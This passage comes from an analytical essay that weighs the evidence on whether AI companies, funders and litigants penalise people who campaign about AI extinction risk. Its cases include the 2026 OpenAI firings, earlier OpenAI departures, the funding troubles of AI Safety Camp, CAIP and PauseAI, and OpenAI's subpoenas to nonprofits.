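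However, somebody does seem to have told a journalist about one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets, and a company might investigate such a leak whatever it thought of safety research. When Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October, it too told its employees not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI had also tolerated the three researchers' public complaints before the leak. Balesni's estimate of the odds of extinction was already public on X, so OpenAI would not have needed to look at his phone if that estimate had been the problem.

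A third explanation is an honest mistake. People whose jobs involve talking to outside safety researchers are the first people a leak investigator will suspect. Tired and frightened managers might then mistake disappearing messages, which Korbak calls a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, for a cover-up. In posts that The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes, Balesni wrote that part of him wished it had been "just a badly executed investigation" mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep. On this account, the three would probably have kept their jobs if they had stayed out of safety advocacy, even though nobody meant to punish them for it.

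OpenAI's investigators also questioned other employees. The best evidence would be how the company treated any of them who had disappearing chats with outsiders but no history of criticising it. Retaliation would look much more likely if OpenAI kept such a person and much less likely if it fired them, but only OpenAI can make this comparison. It would also help to know how many OpenAI employees use disappearing messages at all.

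On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Sam Altman for some of this information in a letter containing 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

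The three researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their firings as an excuse to end or restrict its work with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. The blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judges that they fall well short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. All three fired researchers agree. The worst of what they feared did not happen, but outside access stayed narrow. The terms could reflect a wish to hide safety problems, or mainly a fear of leaks.

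Even if OpenAI did retaliate, it is unclear whether it did so over public campaigning about extinction, because the disputed activities are internal proposals and conversations with auditors. The three firings also came out of one investigation, within minutes of each other, so they are closer to one data point than three for estimating how often AI companies fire campaigners.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

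Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* compares the 2026 dismissals with OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Aschenbrenner had worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information by sharing a document with three outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the document was harmless brainstorming.

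In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had removed the confidential parts before sharing the document. He said the only secret OpenAI could point to was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, and that this was already public. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming with its investigators because he couldn't remember whom he had sent the document to.

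He says the trouble began with a different document, a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop spies, above all Chinese ones, from stealing its technology. He shared the memo with the board after a serious security incident, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. When OpenAI later fired him, he says, it told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

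If that is accurate, it is better evidence of motive than anything the three researchers have from 2026, because OpenAI itself would have named the complaint as the deciding factor. But the only evidence is Aschenbrenner's word, and OpenAI's October 2026 statement that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns amounts to a denial. Thezvi suspects that OpenAI decided to say less the next time because telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong had made the company look worse.

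Aschenbrenner may have been dismissed for other reasons. He had declined to sign the employees' letter demanding that OpenAI's board resign during its fight with Altman in November 2023, and he says investigators later asked him about his loyalty to the company. He also admitted that he could have been more diplomatic. It is a stretch to call him a campaigner about extinction at that point, because his memo was about espionage and he sent it to his own board.

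An OpenAI employee who discussed the case online, evidently before the 2026 dismissals, could think of nobody except Aschenbrenner whom the company had even arguably fired for acting on a belief in extinction risk. The employee called the circumstances complicated, and thought that others at OpenAI had probably gone as far as Aschenbrenner without being fired for it. According to the employee, most worried staff who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Records would list these departures as resignations, even where OpenAI had prompted them by sidelining the person.

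### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in the same month because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI smarter than people. He refused to sign a non-disparagement clause in his exit papers, though he understood that OpenAI would take away his vested equity if he didn't sign within 60 days.

Companies often offer departing staff extra money in exchange for silence, and someone who declines is no worse off. Kokotajlo, however, stood to lose about $2 million in vested equity, which is stock an employee has already earned, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit documents. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million was due to vest, then offered it to him if he would sign the exit documents. He also refused, but the equity he gave up was not yet his.

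Kokotajlo and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the money. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision and they parted. After the terms became public, OpenAI promised to change them. Kokotajlo welcomed the promise but was worried that the company had acted only under public pressure, and that leaders who had approved the policy said they hadn't known about it. At least one critic noted that OpenAI had said it did not intend to enforce the old agreements, which is weaker than cancelling them. A former employee who needs the money might reasonably stay quiet while such a clause remains in the agreement.

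The cause of Kokotajlo's threatened loss is unusually clear because OpenAI had put the terms in writing. But the clause applied to complaints about pay as much as to warnings about extinction. In practice, it most affected people who were leaving to warn the public, since few others wanted to criticize OpenAI enough to give up $2 million.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, described the company's attitude quite differently that June while criticising an open letter that asked AI companies to protect employees who disclose risks. He said people at AI companies had always been free to worry about catastrophe in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they did not share confidential information. He expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff reserved the right to go public with what they learned.

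Achiam's rule fits the 2026 dismissals fairly well if OpenAI's account of them is accurate. It doesn't fit the exit papers, in which OpenAI threatened people for any criticism, confidential or not. The rule also protects employees only if they know what it allows. Balesni thought he was complying because he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess".

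### John Sherman at the Center for AI Safety

In the next case, the employer itself warned of extinction risk. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the one-sentence statement of 2023, hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and national spokesman. Sherman was a prize-winning journalist who had started a podcast about AI extinction risk in late 2023 and built it up to more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers. The centre's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, quoted his blunt explanation that extinction from AI meant "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

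Sherman held the job only briefly. Liron Shapira, the podcaster and PauseAI US volunteer, announced on X that the centre had fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI labs if they understood how large the risk was. The remark seems to have surfaced in a compilation of clips from his show.

Effective altruists who discussed the case online disagreed about what Sherman meant. Some took the remark as a prediction about how people would react, and one thought it perfectly reasonable given the stakes he was describing. Another commenter thought it came close to calling for people to burn the labs down, and conceded that it was legal but worried about how an unstable listener might take it. A third replied that Sherman had not called for violence and was not responsible for what a listener might do.

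The centre explained itself in a post on X. One commenter who reread the post thought it could only mean that the centre was giving in to public pressure, or that it had not realised Sherman would say such things and considered them a firing offence. The second would be a little embarrassing, since he had been podcasting for 18 months when it hired him. Another commenter was more forgiving, arguing that an organisation that lobbies for legislation needs allies and that one employee's remark can make everyone else's work harder. Perhaps people should say what Sherman said, the commenter suggested, but from a different organisation.

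Sherman's dismissal has the clearest cause of these cases, because critics and defenders of the centre both attributed it to a public remark. The centre appears to have dismissed him for talking about attacks on AI companies. His belief in extinction risk can't have been the problem, since the centre had just hired him to spread it, and his tone can hardly have been either, since he had already used the word "slaughtered". A nonprofit in another field might well do the same if its spokesman talked about the public destroying laboratories. It is unclear who, if anyone, pressed the centre to act.

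### Collin Burns and the government job

In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests the most advanced AI models. The department then gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started as director. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall. An earlier version of her story said that Burns would be leaving the centre, and a note at the end records the change. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*, published about three months later, describes Burns as the centre's previous director and reports that the administration forced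 Burns out after four days. The two reports may describe the same few days but differ on whether onboarding counts as having started the job.

The accounts also differ on the reason for Burns's removal. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Straight Arrow News attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. That is plausible, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

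Neither report mentions anything Burns said about extinction, so this looks like a penalty for association with an employer. An Anthropic engineer who dismissed the extinction risk might have met the same objection. The job was also insecure for others. Fall resigned after about three months, the third head of the centre to leave in roughly a year.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces the posts. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic understood it but felt trapped in a race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He wanted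 American companies to agree to slow down, and thought a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary.

Coxon also said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He chose this loss, and it was probably a large one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he may have given up valuable stock as well as his salary, depending on how much stock he had already earned. He did not complain in his posts of any threat or pressure from Anthropic. But because he resigned, we can't tell how Anthropic would have treated him if he had written the same posts and stayed.

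Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger replied to him the next day, calling him correct and making a blunt statement about the odds of extinction. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, counted two current employees who publicly agreed with Coxon. Samuel Marks and Joe Benton both backed Coxon's account of what people at the company believe.

By 13 September, when the thread had reached 169 million views, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). After that it would have been awkward for Anthropic to discipline anyone for saying the same. Huamani's report, from two days after the resignation, mentions no action against the employees who agreed, but that was far too early for a missed promotion or a loss of influence to show, and outsiders might never hear about either.

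Hubinger's endorsement was also safer for him than it looks. He agreed with Coxon about the danger but said that Anthropic was trying its best, whereas Coxon had said it was not acting responsibly. He added that the risk from present models was low, citing the company's own risk report. He was therefore repeating, in much plainer words, what his employer had already published.

Hubinger and Balesni both said publicly, while working for leading AI companies, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, though Hubinger was speaking only of the next decade. OpenAI fired Balesni, and the head of Anthropic largely agreed with the warning Hubinger had endorsed. Because a leak investigation came between Balesni's post and his dismissal, the two cases cannot show that OpenAI punishes a belief that Anthropic tolerates. They do suggest that stating the belief, even with a probability, is not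 enough by itself to end a career at a leading AI company.

### Refusals to hire

No applicant, named or anonymous, seems to have given a public first-hand account of being turned down by an employer for campaigning about extinction risk. The closest example is the Burns case, which is second-hand and concerns ties to a company.

This is only weak evidence that such refusals are rare. Rejected applicants seldom learn the real reason, and the hiring manager may never have put it into words. A company can screen out worried people without any policy against them, for example by preferring candidates who seem to suit a fast-moving team. One writer on the incentives of AI companies compared this with discrimination against women, which also doesn't require a written rule. The same writer warned that if people respond to every piece of evidence against discrimination by supposing a subtler kind,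 they will find it in companies where there is none.

The OpenAI employee who discussed Aschenbrenner's firing also wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that those who do join and care a lot often leave because of the stress. A shortage of worried people at an AI company could therefore result from the company's choices, their own, or both, and counting the staff would not show which.

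Some employers want to hire people who speak out about AI risk. The Center for AI Safety recruited Sherman because of his podcast. OpenAI hired Korbak and Balesni after they had led a prominent paper urging the industry to keep its models' reasoning visible. METR hired Greenblatt, who had publicly called for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of leaking. But these were established researchers and a journalist with a large audience, so their hiring is weak evidence that employers would want a junior engineer known mainly for protesting outside AI companies.

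## Lost funding and what grantmakers say about it

Rejected grant applicants, like rejected job applicants, seldom learn the real reason, but they have far fewer places to apply. The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna launched it in 2011 and have provided most of its money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, pooled smaller gifts, and the Future of Life Institute also makes grants. Groups that are turned down by all of these can appeal to the public on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects.

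Much of the field's future money will probably come from the companies that campaigners want to restrain. Semafor quotes an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and expects Coefficient Giving to handle a large part of it. The Next Web points out that the money comes from the same few companies whether founders, employees or the companies themselves donate it. Campaigners therefore have reason to be suspicious, but this isn't evidence that anyone refused a particular grant to protect an investment. Tallinn has money in Anthropic and has still funded groups that want to slow AI down.

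Donors also copy one another. When the training programme AI Safety Camp ran short of money, one commenter thought there was an over 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning it down, without knowing what the reason was. A supporter had met dozens of people who liked the camp but thought somewhat less of it because others weren't funding it. One refusal can therefore lead to several more, even if only the first funder had a reason of its own. If that funder disliked the applicant's campaigning, the others could still sincerely say that campaigning had nothing to do with their decisions.

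### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which small teams spend three months on a research or policy project. Remmelt Ellen, its longest-serving organiser, does most of the fundraising. He believes that nobody can make superhuman AI safe, has worked with the protest group Stop AI, and oversees the camp's projects on stopping or pausing AI. The 2024 and 2025 editions each had about five of these projects and roughly five times as many on other subjects.

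The camp's money troubles began when FTX collapsed in 2022. The organisers froze $255,000 of FTX money in case they had to give it back, and in early 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy to replace it. Open Philanthropy declined. That June they froze a year of salaries for three staff, and they ran the next edition as volunteers.

After that they relied mostly on crowdfunding. Ellen's appeal from the winter of 2024–25, *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, listed the previous twelve months' income as $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from SFF's "speculation grantors", who make small early grants. SFF gave nothing in its main round. In the new appeal, the organisers sought up to $300,000 and raised $45,115, slightly more than the $40,000 they needed for a reduced edition.

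In early 2025 a supporter who had taken part in the camp tried to explain why such a popular programme had so little funding. The supporter blamed its broad focus, its low bar for project leaders and its spending on stipends, but also Ellen's public stances, which the supporter said would make a grant "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy even if it otherwise loved the camp. The supporter was guessing that Open Philanthropy feared the association, and admitted to having no experience of grantmaking.

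The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp replied that the leaders' part in Stop AI protests was not a factor. The supporter had cited a post as evidence, but the team made its decision before that post was published. The head of the team also thought that involvement in protests alone was quite unlikely to matter much in decisions about training programmes. The supporter accepted this and promised to correct the post.

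If the reply is honest, it rules out a penalty for protesting, at least in that decision. It doesn't give the actual reason or cover Ellen's other public conduct. Ellen had already suggested that he "did not improve things" by criticising Open Philanthropy online for supporting AI companies. He stood by the criticism but called it "quite in your face". He also gave more practical reasons, chiefly that the camp didn't fit any of the funder's grant programmes and had therefore barely applied. Open Philanthropy had turned down at least one other training group that asked it to replace FTX money, which suggests that the 2023 refusal had little to do with Ellen.

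Linda Linsefors, his co-organiser, nevertheless wrote that Ellen's image was the one thing "we know is getting in the way of funding". She was better placed to know than the supporter, but did not say which funders she meant. Her best evidence was that some people had given anonymously because they didn't want their reputations tied to the camp's. This is direct evidence that some donors feared the association, although these donors still gave. She also noted that money had been scarcer for everyone in AI safety since FTX collapsed. In a case unrelated to Ellen, she said that the Long-Term Future Fund agreed in 2021 to pay a colleague's salary at another organisation but not hers, because the committee didn't like her.

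A potential donor gave a different reason for not funding the camp. The donor called "stop AI" reasonable and good, but said they would have considered filling the camp's funding gap if Ellen had not been making overconfident and incomprehensible arguments about why AI cannot be controlled. Ellen objected that the donor was judging the arguments without saying what was wrong with them. The donor answered that people had already spent many hours telling Ellen. By this account, the camp lost a possible donation because of how Ellen reasons and argues, not because he believes AI is dangerous or wants to stop it.

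Other funders saw the arguments differently. SFF has given $305,000 to a project that tries to turn them into formal mathematics. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher who had debated them with Ellen at length and found them unconvincing, still gave the camp $5,500 because of its record. He recalled that the usual funders had been sceptical of the camp since its first edition, when most people thought AI safety training programmes were unnecessary. The Long-Term Future Fund did, however, give the camp $85,000 in 2021.

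A few people objected to the campaigning itself. One former participant withheld support partly because of Ellen's "stop AI" activism. Austin Chen gave $1,000 but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the polarisation that calls for a pause create and thought he might even prefer AGI to come sooner. An evaluator for SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund, who had been too busy to look closely, guessed that he wasn't very interested in the camp's work on restraining AI, or in most of its other projects. These are the clearest statements that advocacy cost the camp money. But declining to fund a campaign is not a punishment for it, and someone who would like AGI sooner has no reason to pay for a campaign to delay it.

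The statements make it likely that Ellen's reputation cost the camp some private donations, but they give little reason to think that protesting cost it a grant from Open Philanthropy. The camp has survived. According to AI Safety Camp, SFF agreed to match donations one for one until the end of March 2026. By then the camp planned to start more projects on slowing AI down, and it reported on its donation page that the number of stop and pause projects was doubling to ten.

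### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied the US Congress for strong laws against catastrophic AI risk, including a licensing system for advanced AI. It started in 2023 with money from private donors and a grant programme called Lightspeed Grants, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*. Two years later its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to close within 30 days and wrote that the traditional donors had declined to keep it going. CAIP stopped most of its work in June 2025 and laid off most of its staff. To restart, it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months.

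CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in its two years, and three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. A former employee who wrote a long defence of the organisation conceded that nobody really knows how much difference it made.

The same employee began writing believing that funders opposed advocacy, but partly changed their mind. Several people who knew the funding world said that CAIP's troubles came mainly from its own mistakes. They said it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and that disagreements about direction had contributed to two of the founding team leaving early. This account is second-hand, but it deserves some weight because the employee had good reason to prefer a different answer.

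Green-Lowe put more weight on the departure of his co-founder, Thomas Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety and left in the spring of 2024, less than a year after they started. Green-Lowe understood that Larsen had found political change harder than expected and wanted to return to research and writing. When a commenter suggested that funders had lost faith because Larsen had, Green-Lowe agreed that they had relied "far too heavily" on his loss of faith. No funder has confirmed this, but it is plausible, since people who can't easily measure the results of lobbying may rely instead on their trust in whoever is doing it.

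Funders may also have set a higher bar for advocacy than for research. A weak research paper wastes money, but clumsy lobbying can also make an issue partisan, help to pass a bad law or exhaust the patience of congressional staff. Green-Lowe reported that at least one major donor tried to estimate how much good a group's bills would do and how close they had come to passing. An ambitious bill can score poorly on that test even if the donor wants it to become law. If it would do ten times as much good as a modest bill but is twenty times less likely to pass, the modest bill scores twice as high. Green-Lowe thought this calculation should have favoured CAIP.

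Open Philanthropy did fund another Washington advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, giving it $3 million in August 2024. That group also works on present-day harms, while CAIP put catastrophe first, so the choice could reflect a dislike of frank talk about catastrophe. But the group also had a larger team with more policymaking experience, and competence alone could explain the choice.

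Hostile press coverage is the weakest explanation. A government relations professional suggested that articles in Politico and elsewhere tying AI safety groups to their rich donors might have made those donors nervous, but did not know whether they had. The former employee said coverage was fairly brutal when CAIP arrived in Washington and had become much friendlier by the time it closed. Unless their fear outlasted the articles, frightened donors would more likely have stayed away at the beginning, but CAIP was raising money then.

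Funders also showed little sign of wanting to punish CAIP for talking about catastrophe. SFF backed it several times. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, had said that CAIP was doing good work and improving quickly. When Green-Lowe asked the donors why they had declined, he learned only that other projects seemed more valuable. He wrote that he would probably have accepted the decision if somebody had told him whom CAIP had offended or which of its proposals were unrealistic.

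### PauseAI, PauseAI US and the charge against Open Philanthropy

The PauseAI groups are small by the standards of the field, and they raise money separately.

| Group | Yearly cost | Finances in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | $300,000 to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned | Expected to run out of money in October |
| PauseAI UK | About £100,000 | PauseAI's support was due to end in June; an appeal had raised about £5,000 by then |
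| PauseAI US | $440,000 | Aimed to raise $1 million |

PauseAI France is better established, with over a hundred paying members and its own staff.

PauseAI US began with gifts to Holly Elmore. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she writes that donations of roughly $400 to $10,000 from individuals allowed her to leave her job and organise. She also received a Lightspeed grant. By late 2024 the group had money only until the end of the year. Elmore explained in *AMA PauseAI US needs money* that SFF had made it some speculation grants but gave it nothing in that year's main round. A public appeal then raised $100,000, which PauseAI US described as more than a third of what it needed for 2025. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute's list of grants included $200,000 for PauseAI US.

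When a commenter mentioned PauseAI US's fundraising challenges, Elmore replied that the group had many funders and was probably healthier than charities that depend on Open Philanthropy. The figures partly support her. PauseAI US planned to spend $440,000 in a year, while PauseAI, which is far milder in tone, had spent under $600,000 in its first three years. If funders were mainly put off by harsh language, PauseAI should have had more money. But American donors may have more to give, and Elmore may be better at asking for it.

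In late 2024, Elmore wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". About a year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she said that in 2023 Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, and that it had lied to her because doing so served Anthropic's interests. She did not repeat the reasons it had given, so readers can't judge them.

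Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. In the discussion of CAIP's closure, one commenter thought that ties like this might affect grants, but did not doubt that the funder's leaders were sincere. The commenter suspected that organisations hire people who already share their outlook, which would produce a bias without anyone lying. This charge is more modest than Elmore's and more likely to be true, but just as hard to prove from outside.

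Nobody from Open Philanthropy replied to Elmore in that discussion. The nearest thing to an answer is an older comment by the employee who praised CAIP. Asked about Elmore and PauseAI, the employee was unsure what to think. A protest at which activists gave Meta staff copies of a research paper seemed good to the employee. Calling for a pause seemed "complicated", because it might put off the experts whom politicians consult, and activists of this kind sometimes overstated or simplified their claims. These doubts were about the policy and the manner of the campaign, not about whether AI could kill everyone. The employee also credited the 2023 pause letter with starting a public conversation that helped other groups in Europe, which would be an odd thing to say if the aim were to protect Anthropic. But this was one person's opinion, and we can't infer from it why the organisation decided as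 it did.

### Research money and advocacy money

Individual refusals might matter less if funders as a whole supported advocacy generously. By most estimates they don't, although the estimates are rough.

*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 appeal to donors, searched for the word "policy" in a list of 158 grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025 from its fund for advanced AI, and found three for policy work, or about 2%. The writer admitted that this wasn't the most robust method, and a commenter named five more policy grants of over $1 million each, which raises the share to at least 5%. Most of these eight grants went to think tanks, research centres and training schemes rather than groups that campaign in public. Coefficient Giving meanwhile gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers.

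The appeal also contrasts more than $100 million of federal lobbying by the AI industry in 2025 with $310,000 by the biggest AI safety lobbying group. The comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a whole industry against one organisation, but no plausible correction would close it. CAIP's former employee's best guess was that 2.5% of AI safety money goes to direct advocacy, or about $20 million out of $800 million a year, but the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15% because funders do not publish all their grants.

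These figures don't measure how often funders turn advocates down, because they count grants and not applications. If advocates send in 3% of the applications and receive 3% of the money, funders are treating them no worse than anyone else. The former employee counted more than ten fellowships that train AI safety researchers and none that leads directly into advocacy, so a shortage of experienced applicants may partly explain why advocates receive so little.

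The law explains some of the gap. American charities registered as 501(c)(3)s may lobby only a little and may not support candidates. 501(c)(4) groups can lobby freely, but gifts to them are not tax-deductible, and most foundations and donor funds cannot give to them. In the appeal's worked example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a research charity ends up about $659,000 poorer, while the same gift to a lobbying group costs the full $1 million. But the law can't be the main cause. Another commenter pointed out that PauseAI US and the research and advocacy group Palisade Research are 501(c)(3)s and are also short of money.

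Doubts about effectiveness, fear of association and penalties for speech are much harder to tell apart. The Open Philanthropy employee who commented on PauseAI also listed personal criteria for good advocacy: doing work that suits one's skills, making claims that are accurate and not misleading, keeping the issue bipartisan, and not making enemies where possible. An applicant could fail the last of these just by saying publicly that AI companies are endangering everyone. Funders would refuse that applicant if they believed angry campaigns backfire, disliked angry campaigners, or feared being linked to one, and in all three cases they could truthfully describe the application as weak on strategy.

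Some evidence suggests that there is no general ban on such work. *Where I am donating in 2024* found no strategy that Open Philanthropy had explicitly blacklisted, and the funder has made a grant to Palisade. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, written from outside the funder, argues that Coefficient Giving's concern for its reputation makes it wary of politically charged work, especially work that opposes particular companies. The funder's staff say less than they could, and the Open Philanthropy employee explained that openness could harm the groups it supports in an increasingly adversarial climate.

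Green-Lowe would like funders to score applications against written criteria. He spent five years running such a process for homelessness services, in which judges awarded points for stated results and anyone could look up the scores. Outsiders could then see whether outspoken applicants lost points for poor results or for their reputation, or lost the grant despite a high score. Before publishing the proposal, he sent it to the five largest institutional funders. Several people offered corrections, but by his account none changed his finding that funders judge most AI governance applications informally. He is a rejected applicant with a grievance, and written criteria can also be biased, but nobody outside the funders can currently check his complaint or their denials.

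### Advocates who gained money

Some advocates have been well funded. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI and takes the results to Congress, reported in 2026 that it had received about $2.3 million in twelve months, most of it from SFF. That is more than CAIP would have needed for a year. The institute says openly that its subject is catastrophic risk, so at least one large funder was willing to pay for advocacy on that subject after CAIP had closed.

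Far larger sums have gone into electoral politics. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and has several political action committees, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The total is over 130 times what PauseAI had spent in three years. Public First Action's organisers credited a backlash against the industry's own spending on elections. The group campaigns for rules on AI and does not ask anyone to stop building it, so its fundraising is better evidence of donors' support for regulation than of their support for a pause.

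Many of the group's donors are unknown. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises it for using a 501(c)(4) to obscure where its money comes from. Some of these donors may want anonymity for the same reason as AI Safety Camp's anonymous donors, though American political donors often prefer not to be named, whatever cause they support. All this money came in before Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, so we can't tell from it whether the surge of attention that followed has made funders more willing to pay for campaigns about extinction.

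## Subpoenas, political attacks and public hostility

Lawsuits, election spending and arrests are better documented than rejected grant applications. Court papers, campaign finance filings and criminal charges are public, so there is little dispute about whether these things happened. People disagree about why they happened, and it is often unclear whether the people sued, opposed or arrested were campaigning about AI extinction risk at all.

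### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, sued OpenAI to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit business. OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena groups that had criticised the restructuring. By 20 October 2025, at least seven nonprofits had said they had received subpoenas: Encode, The Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

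Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. On 19 August a man came to his home with legal papers. Johnston was away in California, so he received the two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the organisation. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded The Midas Project, when and how much. The organisation had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, and Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI whether Elon Musk funded him. OpenAI also wanted every document and message about its own governance and restructuring. Johnston had just helped publish a long report on the company's history that drew on confidential conversations with former employees, so full compliance would have exposed his sources.

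The same month, a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments in the lawsuit. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In a thread on X, Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reported on the thread in October, after the governor had signed the bill.

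The subpoena to Calvin contained nine requests, which thezvi's *OpenAI #15* prints in full. Most are about Musk, Meta or attempts to buy OpenAI, but three go much further and cover all of Encode's funding sources, everything it has about OpenAI's structure, and all its documents and communications about SB 53. OpenAI reportedly also asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for its communications about two other California bills, including SB 1047.

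Neither Calvin nor Johnston gave OpenAI everything it wanted. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. It sent OpenAI a formal objection and says it never heard back. Lawyers told Johnston that he didn't have to produce all the documents. He told Field that when he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one said the dispute between OpenAI and Musk was the reason.

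The insurer refused Johnston because it was worried about the lawsuit, a plainer reason than campaigners usually get, and nothing suggests that it cared about his views on AI. He applied after the subpoena had arrived, when a claim was most likely, and an insurer might refuse any small organisation in that position. He did not say how many companies he had tried, and he was the only recipient Field interviewed who described this problem.

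### OpenAI's explanation

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to Calvin on X that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that Encode had put itself into the case by filing a brief. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode, because the group had not fully disclosed its funding. When people pointed to the request about SB 53, he replied that lawyers usually begin by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate what the other side will produce. He also said that OpenAI's law firm had used its usual contractor, that deputies often serve papers as a part-time job, and that the contractor had called Calvin to arrange a time.

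Much of OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Musk was trying to do the company serious harm, as even Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, said while criticising the subpoenas. The explanation fits Encode's brief and the questions about Musk's money quite well, but it fits the other recipients less well. Johnston said that neither he nor his organisation had any part in the lawsuit, and Kwon replied that The Midas Project had campaigned against the same restructuring that Musk opposed. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena even though it says it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

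Kwon's account of OpenAI's position on SB 53 is also hard to accept in full. He wrote that the company had not opposed the bill and had only offered comments to align it with other standards. But in a letter to the governor's office, OpenAI had asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from the bill's main requirements. The company therefore had an interest in knowing whom Encode was talking to about the bill, whatever its lawyers intended.

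OpenAI's silence after Encode objected doesn't show whether the company meant to intimidate the group or its lawyers had simply asked for too much. If OpenAI wanted to frighten a small group while lawmakers were debating the bill, delivering the subpoena would have been enough. But the lawyers might also have dropped an overly broad request once the time for gathering evidence ran out, which Kwon wrote had happened. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, found it "really hard" to see how the nonprofits' funding mattered to the lawsuit. He told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

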